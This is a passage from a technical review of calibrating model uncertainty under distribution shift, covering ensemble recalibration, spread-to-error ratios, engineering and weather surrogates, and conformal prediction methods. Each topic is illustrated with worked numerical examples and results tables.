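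The same trade-off appeared with other ways of lowering confidence. One training method combined label smoothing and entropy regularisation. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the true class from 1 to, at the strength used here with ten classes, 0.955, and gives each other class 0.005. Entropy regularisation adds a reward for spreading probability across the classes. Without any recalibration, single networks trained from scratch with both techniques had the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks. Ensembles of such models were also better calibrated under shift in every task, but often worse on familiar data. After recalibration, the choice of training loss made no consistent difference.

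### Adding unrelated images

Another method adds images unrelated to the task to the recalibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, such as fabrics and surfaces, even for medical tasks. Each texture image is assigned the same target probability for every class, since no class is correct. About one texture image for every ten ordinary images worked well.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.88 and is right 88% of the time, so it needs no scaling. If ten textures, each with a target of 0.5, are added to 100 ordinary images and the classifier is just as confident about them, the average target falls to (88 + 5)/110, or about 0.85. The fitted temperature then rises from 1 to 1.17, which lowers confidence to 0.85 for all inputs, including familiar ones.

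For single models, this improved calibration under shift in all eight tasks, but it often made results somewhat worse on familiar data. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures did about as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data, which sets a separate temperature for each image and also needs unrelated images. Most of the complicated method's benefit therefore seems to come from the unrelated images.

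For ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse. On retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, the calibration error grew even under shift, and it grew more on familiar data. This fits the explanation for the order of scaling. Averaging already lowers confidence, and lowering it again can go too far. The advice to practitioners is therefore to use unrelated images when recalibrating a single model but not when recalibrating the members of an ensemble.

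### Combining a standard and a robust model

Recalibrating before averaging has a different purpose when the members are accurate on different kinds of data. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined two models for each task. The standard model was more accurate on familiar data, while the robust model, trained to rely less on misleading cues, was more accurate after a shift. They chose a temperature for each model so that its average confidence on familiar data matched its accuracy, then averaged the two models' probabilities. Here are the mean accuracies over 11 natural shifts.

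| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Average of both, each calibrated first | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Calibrating each model before averaging stops the more overconfident one from dominating the ensemble. Suppose there are two classes, and the standard model gives class A a probability of 0.99 where 0.70 would be calibrated, while the robust model gives class B 0.80. The plain average gives A 0.595, so the ensemble predicts A. After calibration, the average for A falls to 0.45 and the ensemble predicts B. Scaling after averaging could not change the prediction, because it preserves the ranking of the classes.

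Across 14 datasets, including three with artificial shifts, calibrating the members before combining them raised accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%. Choosing the members' weights to maximise accuracy on familiar data gave 72.1% on shifted data. Those weights suit familiar conditions and can favour the standard model too heavily.

Both models were unreliable under shift even after calibration. Calibration error rose from 1.6% on familiar data to 11.3% on shifted data for one model, and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the other. The standard model could even be more confident than the robust one while less accurate. Averaging the two models still worked, provided that the cues used by the standard model weakened or disappeared.

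When those cues reversed, the ensemble did worse than the robust model alone. In one artificial dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water during training, and the shifted test swaps the backgrounds. On the hardest group, the standard model was 60.4% accurate and the robust model 88.1%, with the ensemble in between.

Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that calibrating members before combining them does not help when they differ only in their random seeds. These findings are compatible with those of Roschewitz and colleagues, who used more varied members and measured calibration under shift. Kumar and colleagues' main results concern accuracy, so they support calibrating different kinds of models before combining them but provide little evidence about whether the ensemble's probabilities can be trusted.

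### The spread-to-error ratio

For models of physical systems, such as the weather, the usual check compares the spread of an ensemble with its error. The spread is the square root of the average variance between members, and the error is the root mean squared error of their mean. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) gives the ratio with a correction for the number of members $M$:

$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error}}$$

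The correction follows from treating the truth as one more draw from the same distribution as the members. If that distribution has variance $V$, the truth has variance $V$ around the distribution's mean, and the ensemble mean has variance $V/M$. The expected squared error is therefore $V(M+1)/M$, while the expected squared spread is $V$. The error of a perfect ensemble is about 10% larger than its spread with five members and 1% larger with 50.

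A spread-to-error ratio below 1 usually means that the members agree too closely. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) notes that bias also affects the ratio. If a large ensemble has a spread of 1 degree that correctly describes the random errors, but every forecast also has a warm bias of 1 degree, the error is 1.41 degrees and the ratio is 0.71.

*Predict-Project-Renoise* calls a ratio of 1 between spread and error necessary but not sufficient for calibration. Suppose a large ensemble has a spread of 2 and an error of 1 in half the cases, and a spread of 1 and an error of 2 in the other half. The mean squared spread and mean squared error are both 2.5, so the ratio is 1 even though the ensemble is more certain where it is less accurate.

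A related measure, z-RMS, divides each error by its own predicted standard deviation before squaring and averaging. Its scale is reversed, so values above 1 mean the predicted uncertainty is too small. In the same example, z-RMS is 1.46 because cases with small predicted spreads and large errors count heavily.

### Simulation surrogates for engineering

A simulation surrogate is a network trained to imitate a slow physical simulation. Engineers can use it to test many designs and run the full simulation only where the surrogate seems unreliable. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared three methods for predicting air pressure and friction on the surface of cars. They trained the surrogates only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the rear, and tested them on 100 new cars in each of three body styles.

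Each of the ensemble's five members predicted a single value at every point, without a variance, so the ensemble's uncertainty was only the spread between their predictions. Dropout's uncertainty was likewise the spread between 20 runs. The third method replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on the distance from the training examples, and also learned a variance for the remaining errors.

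Tangsali and colleagues measured the raw uncertainties, then multiplied each method's standard deviations by one factor per output, fitted on 100 other fastbacks. The table shows z-RMS, with the coverage of 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Fastback, raw | Fastback, rescaled | Notchback, rescaled | Estate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 3.05 (68%) | 0.99 (95%) | 1.05 (95%) | 1.06 (95%) |
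| Dropout | 4.27 (51%) | 1.00 (95%) | 1.11 (93%) | 1.13 (93%) |
| Gaussian process | 1.25 (90%) | 1.00 (95%) | 1.21 (93%) | 1.34 (91%) |

The ensemble's raw intervals were far too narrow even for familiar cars, because the networks made similar errors, which don't show up as disagreement between them. Failure to allow for noise was not the cause, since the simulations contain no random noise. The Gaussian process did better at first, mainly because of its learned variance. The part of its uncertainty that depends on distance from the training data had a standard deviation only about a tenth of the total.

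After rescaling, the ensemble's intervals held up best on the new body styles, but its uncertainty grew more slowly than its errors. Its pressure error was 35% higher on estates than on fastbacks, while its predicted uncertainty was only 11% higher. The ratio of uncertainty growth to error growth was 0.82 (1.108/1.346), compared with 0.87 for dropout and 0.84 for the Gaussian process. Rescaling cannot improve this ratio, because it multiplies the uncertainty for both body styles by the same factor.

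The ensemble had the most stable intervals and the lowest growth ratio on the same cars. One reason the two measures differ is that the growth ratio covers only pressure, whose errors increased most, while z-RMS averages over pressure and three components of friction. An engineer who cares about pressure at the rear of the car should not rely on the overall z-RMS.

Disagreement was still useful for spotting estates. The ensemble gave a random estate higher average uncertainty than a random fastback 88% of the time, compared with 65% for dropout and 72% for the Gaussian process. No method did much better than chance on notchbacks, but the errors there were only about 4% higher, so there was little to detect.

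Drag is the sum of forces over the whole surface. One can estimate its uncertainty by calculating the drag for each member and taking the spread, or by combining the uncertainties of the surface points as if they were independent. For the ensemble, the first method gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times as large as the second. Errors at neighbouring points tend to go in the same direction, so they do not cancel. If 100 points each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 10 if they are independent and 100 if they move together. For dropout, the two methods differed by a factor of only 1.1, which suggests that its runs differ in small local ways rather than across whole regions.

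Neither calculation reliably identified the cars with the largest drag errors. Averaging did not help much with the shift either, as the ensemble's drag error on estates was 9.9%, about the same as its first member's 9.7%.

Two other tests included dropout and the Gaussian process but no ensemble. On wings at steeper or shallower angles than in training, z-RMS after rescaling was 2.0 for dropout and 4.7 for the Gaussian process. In simulated car crashes, the Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large on two of the seven test designs as on the others, but its predicted uncertainty was no higher. It is unclear whether an ensemble's intervals would stay as well calibrated under these conditions as they did when the body style changed.

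### Learned weather ensembles

Weather forecasters have used ensembles for decades, running a physical model several times from slightly different starting conditions. Newer systems learn from past weather and often produce the whole ensemble by running one network with different random noise.

*FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that its global forecasting system had a spread-to-error ratio near 1 for forecasts made during 2020. The spread was somewhat too large at first and too small between 24 and 200 hours ahead, then gradually approached the right size. GenCast, a competing system, mostly had too much spread. The paper suggests the two differ because of their training objectives.

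A regional system called HRRRCast provides a more direct comparison of objectives. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) tests a ten-member ensemble from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic forecasts step by step. Its spread was too small for many weather variables and forecast lengths. A separate model trained on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, came much closer to a ratio of 1. This proper scoring rule is

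$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the outcome. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second rewards spread. If the outcome is 20 degrees and two members both predict 18, their estimated score is 2. If they predict 18 and 22, each is still wrong by 2, but the estimated score is 0. The HRRRCast comparison model produced two members for each training example so that it could estimate the second term.

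A deep ensemble's spread is a by-product of random starts and may be much too small, as it was for the cars, whereas training on CRPS adjusts the spread to the errors in the training data. Such training does not ensure that spread and error will still match in conditions the model has never seen. A year of weather is also a milder test than a new body shape, so a ratio near 1 in 2020 is better evidence of calibration in ordinary use than under a large shift.

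### Missing tests of mixtures of experts

None of the four benchmarks (by Ovadia, Seligmann, Roschewitz and Tangsali, each with colleagues) includes a mixture of experts. The driving-scene study comes closest, but its test on unfamiliar scenes had no deep ensemble. A fair test would train a mixture and a deep ensemble on the same data with similar amounts of computation, then measure both on the same shifts. It should cover both changes in how often known regimes occur and conditions that no expert has learned, because a gate might handle the first kind of shift well and still be confidently wrong on the second.

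## Intervals with a coverage guarantee

An ensemble's spread can be several times too small, and training an ensemble or a mixture of experts does not control how often outcomes fall inside its intervals. Conformal prediction addresses this after training by using the model's errors on held-out cases to set the width of its intervals. It works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but it assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

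### Split conformal prediction

The most common version sets aside calibration cases that play no part in training. For an ensemble with combined mean $\mu(x)$ and spread $\sigma(x)$, the steps are:

1. Train the ensemble, then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of the $n$ calibration cases, compute the score $s_i = |y_i - \mu(x_i)|/\sigma(x_i)$, which is the error in units of the spread.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Here $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage, and the brackets mean rounding up.
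4. For a new input, predict the interval $\mu(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 3.2. If the ensemble predicts 20 degrees with a spread of 0.5, the interval runs from 18.4 to 21.6. With a spread of 2, it runs from 13.6 to 26.4.

The guarantee follows from counting. The new case will also have a score once its outcome is known, which makes 100 scores in all. If the new case is no different in kind from the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the general result, in which the upper limit assumes no tied scores:

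$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{outcome in interval}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite, so a finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target. The guaranteed coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. For a 90% target, the true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and about 1 point with 999.

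As *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026) notes, the guarantee does not require $\sigma$ to measure uncertainty. If the spread is three times too small everywhere, the threshold comes out three times as large. If the spread is unrelated to the errors, coverage is still correct but the intervals are wide in the wrong places, so a better ensemble makes the intervals more useful without strengthening the guarantee.

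The same paper uses the intervals to decide which cases need a full test. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the stress on a part exceeds a limit. She accepts the prediction if the whole interval lies on one side of the limit and runs a full test otherwise. With 90% coverage, at most 10% of all cases can be both wrong and untested. But if 80% of cases go to a full test, up to half of the predictions she accepts could still be wrong.

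### Exchangeability

The counting argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a distribution shift usually violates this assumption. If the errors behind the scores are normally distributed and double in size while the ensemble's spread stays the same, the new scores tend to rank near the top, and the coverage of 90% intervals falls to 59%.

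Exchangeability can also fail without an obvious shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested predictions of the remaining life of simulated jet engines, with many measurements from each engine. With a 95% target, split conformal prediction covered 96% of cases from new engines when whole engines were held out for calibration. Holding out individual measurements at random instead lowered coverage to 90%, and to 78% in the worst band of remaining life. The model had then trained on other measurements from the same engines, so its calibration errors were smaller than its errors on new engines. With repeated measurements, one should therefore hold out whole patients, machines or sensors.

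### Average coverage and coverage within a regime

The guarantee applies to average coverage over all cases. Suppose 90% of cases are calm and have 95% coverage, while 10% are turbulent and have 45%. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. If half the cases become turbulent, the average falls to 70%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example in which a doctor's intervals could contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

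Intervals of constant width would give these figures if errors were normally distributed and about 3.3 times as large in turbulent cases as in others. Scaling the intervals by an ensemble's spread helps to the extent that the spread grows with the errors. The table shows the results of recalibrating with three different spreads when 10% of cases are still turbulent.

| Spread in turbulent cases | Coverage, calm | Coverage, turbulent | Average, 10% turbulent | Average, 50% turbulent |
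|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calm cases | 95% | 45% | 90% | 70% |
| Twice as large | 92% | 72% | 90% | 82% |
| 3.3 times as large | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A changing mix of data has a similar effect. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests image classifiers in 100 environments, each with its own mix of 15 kinds of data. With one type of network and score, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage, close to the 90% target, but coverage had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between environments. Weighting the calibration cases to match each environment reduced this to 0.3 points.

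### A threshold for each group

The simplest remedy is to calibrate calm and turbulent cases separately. Each group then has its own 90% coverage guarantee, so average coverage stays at 90% however the mix changes.

This requires knowing the group of each new case and having enough calibration cases in every group. If only 10 of 99 calibration cases are turbulent, the turbulent threshold is the largest of the 10 scores, and one unusual case can make every turbulent interval very wide. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) has this problem with four planning models, each trained for a different area and given its own threshold based on 12 scenes. With a 90% target, that threshold is again the largest error. The paper also tests whether those errors are exchangeable with errors in a new region. The test rejects exchangeability for two of the four models. Passing is only weak evidence of exchangeability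 for the other two, since a test with 12 scenes can detect only large differences.

When a gate infers the regime, the guarantee applies to the cases that the gate labels turbulent, which may differ from the cases that are actually turbulent. A regime missing from the calibration data has no threshold.

Barber and colleagues recount a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give every input its own guarantee and still produce useful intervals, however finely it divides the cases. If an input such as temperature varies continuously, its exact value in a new case almost certainly never occurred in the calibration data. Without assumptions, nobody can rule out that outcomes behave differently at that value. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every value must therefore produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost all of them.

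A more modest aim is 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Intervals with 99.5% average coverage achieve this, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of its cases. With normally distributed errors, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Useful guarantees are still possible for a limited set of groups chosen in advance, such as groups of patients similar to a given patient.

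### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the inputs become more or less common but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, one can reweight the calibration cases to match the new conditions. Let $w(x)$ be the new frequency of input $x$ divided by the old one. Each calibration score gets the weight

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

where $x$ is the new input. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%. The new input's own share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, counts as an infinite score. If it exceeds 10%, the interval is infinite.

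In the example with calm and turbulent cases, suppose the inputs reveal the regime and the turbulent share rises from 10% to 50%. Calm cases then get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and turbulent cases get 0.5/0.1 = 5. With constant-width intervals, reweighting raises average coverage from 70% back to 90% by making every interval about twice as wide. The 90% holds only on average, because the intervals then contain nearly all calm outcomes but only 80% of turbulent ones.

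Unequal weights also reduce the effective size of the calibration set, which is commonly estimated as $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. With these weights, 89 calm and 10 turbulent cases have an effective size of about 36, so coverage depends more on which cases happen to be in the set.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. They created a shift between the training and test data by sampling some test cases more often than others, and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits.

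| Test data and weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, no weights | 90.2% |
| Shift, no weights | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires many new inputs but no outcomes. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) repeats the test with a method designed to give correct coverage in each group. This method's coverage stayed closer to 90% than the reweighted method's, and its intervals were similar in width.

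The guarantee is exact only if the weights are known and the old and new inputs overlap. Just after an abrupt change, there are too few new inputs to estimate the weights well. If the relation between input and outcome has changed, even perfect weights don't restore the guarantee.

### Adjusting the target after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, uses the outcomes themselves. It makes predictions one after another and changes the miss rate that it aims for, $\alpha_t$, after each outcome:

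$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 90% target and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens later intervals. Each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If $\alpha_t$ drops below zero, the next interval is infinite.

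The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Over $T$ predictions, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, this bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000. The guarantee applies only to the long-run average. A method that gave infinite intervals 90% of the time and empty ones otherwise would also have 90% coverage.

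Suppose constant-width intervals have 90% coverage when 10% of cases are turbulent, and then every case becomes turbulent. Coverage drops to 45%. To bring it back to 90%, $\alpha_t$ must fall from 0.10 to 0.01, which takes 0.09/0.005 = 18 more misses than the target allows under the update rule. Ignoring chance variation, about 55 cases pass before coverage reaches even 80%. A step size of 0.05 would be about ten times faster, but three misses in a row, starting from $\alpha_t = 0.10$, would make the next interval infinite.

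Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility. With a fixed target, coverage moved far from 90% for some stocks, such as Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive target, it stayed within the range expected from chance. However, they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so a short period of poor coverage would hardly show. For example, 18 extra misses would lower the average by only 3.6 points.

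They also found that coverage fluctuated much more when the scores were raw errors instead of errors divided by the predicted variance. The adaptive rule has less to correct when an ensemble or another model estimates the scale well. Their analysis shows that when data switch between hidden regimes, coverage can stay above the target in some regimes and below it in others, even if the long-run average is right.

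The rule also needs outcomes to arrive promptly, and the best step size depends on how fast conditions change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves bounds that hold over shorter periods and don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method meant to further shorten the delay in adapting, though any rule that learns from misses can respond only after the first ones happen.

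### Calibration with experts

A mixture of experts can also help set the width of the intervals. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (Badkul and Xie, 2025) introduced TESSERA, which predicts how strongly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein. TESSERA divides every error by a scale taken from four experts, which is either their disagreement or the noise they predict. It then applies one threshold to all cases, not a separate threshold for each expert as the title might suggest.

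Badkul and Xie used 350,400 protein–molecule pairs from ChEMBL, a database of measured drug activity. They created a distribution shift by testing on molecules with different core structures from those in the training and calibration data. The target coverage was 90%.

| Intervals | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Expert disagreement, uncalibrated | 48% | 1.49 |
| Predicted noise, uncalibrated | 40% | 1.07 |
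| Split conformal, constant width | 91% | 3.97 |
| TESSERA, expert disagreement | 91% | 4.03 |
| TESSERA, predicted noise | 91% | 4.76 |

Calibration accounts for the improvement in coverage, since the constant-width intervals did just as well and were slightly narrower on average. The experts improved the ranking of cases by their likely error. Another table in the paper gives widths of 4.62 and 4.05 for the two TESSERA versions, so one table may have the labels swapped. Either way, the intervals are too wide for many purposes, because binding strength is on a logarithmic scale and a width of 4 spans a factor of 10,000. Badkul and Xie acknowledge that theory does not guarantee 90% coverage under this shift.

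RareCP (Heurich, Granz and Landgraf, 2026), a method for time series, lets the threshold depend on an inferred regime. Each expert retrieves the past forecasts most similar to the current one, and a gate mixes the errors of those forecasts. The method takes the interval from the quantiles of this mixture and also applies adaptive conformal inference. A related method, MoE-CP, gives more weight to past errors from cases whose gate weights are similar to those of the current case.

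The table shows results at an 80% coverage target for forecasts from TiRex, a pretrained time-series model. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty for misses, and lower is better.

| Method | Score, 10 datasets | Coverage, 10 datasets | Score, 22 datasets | Coverage, 22 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.72 | 79% | 1.09 | 77% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.69 | 80% | 1.06 | 80% |
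| RareCP | 0.61 | 80% | 1.01 | 75% |
| TiRex's own intervals | 0.59 | 80% | 0.83 | 80% |

RareCP beat the other conformal methods on score, but its coverage was too low on the larger and more varied collection. TiRex's own intervals, which need no conformal step, did better on both. Using three experts instead of one improved RareCP's score by only about 1.5%. Most of its advantage over equal weights came from learning which past cases are similar.

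RareCP has no strict coverage guarantee because Heurich and colleagues use the same data to learn the similarities and to calibrate the intervals. When an old regime returns, RareCP can retrieve errors from that regime as soon as the inputs reveal the change. In a new regime, it has no relevant errors to retrieve until outcomes arrive.

### A comparison with deep ensembles

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods with a 95% coverage target on seven engineering datasets, including concrete strength and power-plant output. In the mild shift, new cases were concentrated at one end of the training range. In the severe shift, they lay beyond the range or came from new conditions, such as an unfamiliar engine fault. The table gives average coverage for four of the methods.

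| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Split conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Conformal, reweighted | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of finite intervals |

The ensemble, which has no coverage guarantee, had slightly better coverage than constant-width split conformal prediction under the mild shift and 12 points better under the severe one. The conformal method used decision trees, which predict a constant beyond their training range, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two approaches. The Gaussian process kept the most coverage among the methods that always gave a finite interval, but its intervals were on average two thirds as wide as the range of outcomes.

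The reweighted method gave infinite intervals for 85% of cases under the severe shift. An infinite interval is reasonable when the calibration data contain nothing similar, but the method's finite intervals were not always reliable. For concrete older than any in the training data, it gave finite intervals in 3% of cases, and 67% of those intervals contained the outcome.

The ensemble's intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, even under the severe shift, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were too narrow overall. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether conformal calibration would fix this, but calibrating on familiar data probably would not. The ensemble already covered 96% of familiar cases, so a 95% target would hardly have changed its intervals.

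One dataset came from an air-quality sensor on an Italian street. Intervals from models trained on data from before December covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from the same period. From December to March, the deep ensemble's monthly coverage was 77% to 84%, although the sensor readings stayed almost entirely within their earlier range. The season and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its readings related to the true pollution level. Detecting this change required new reference measurements.
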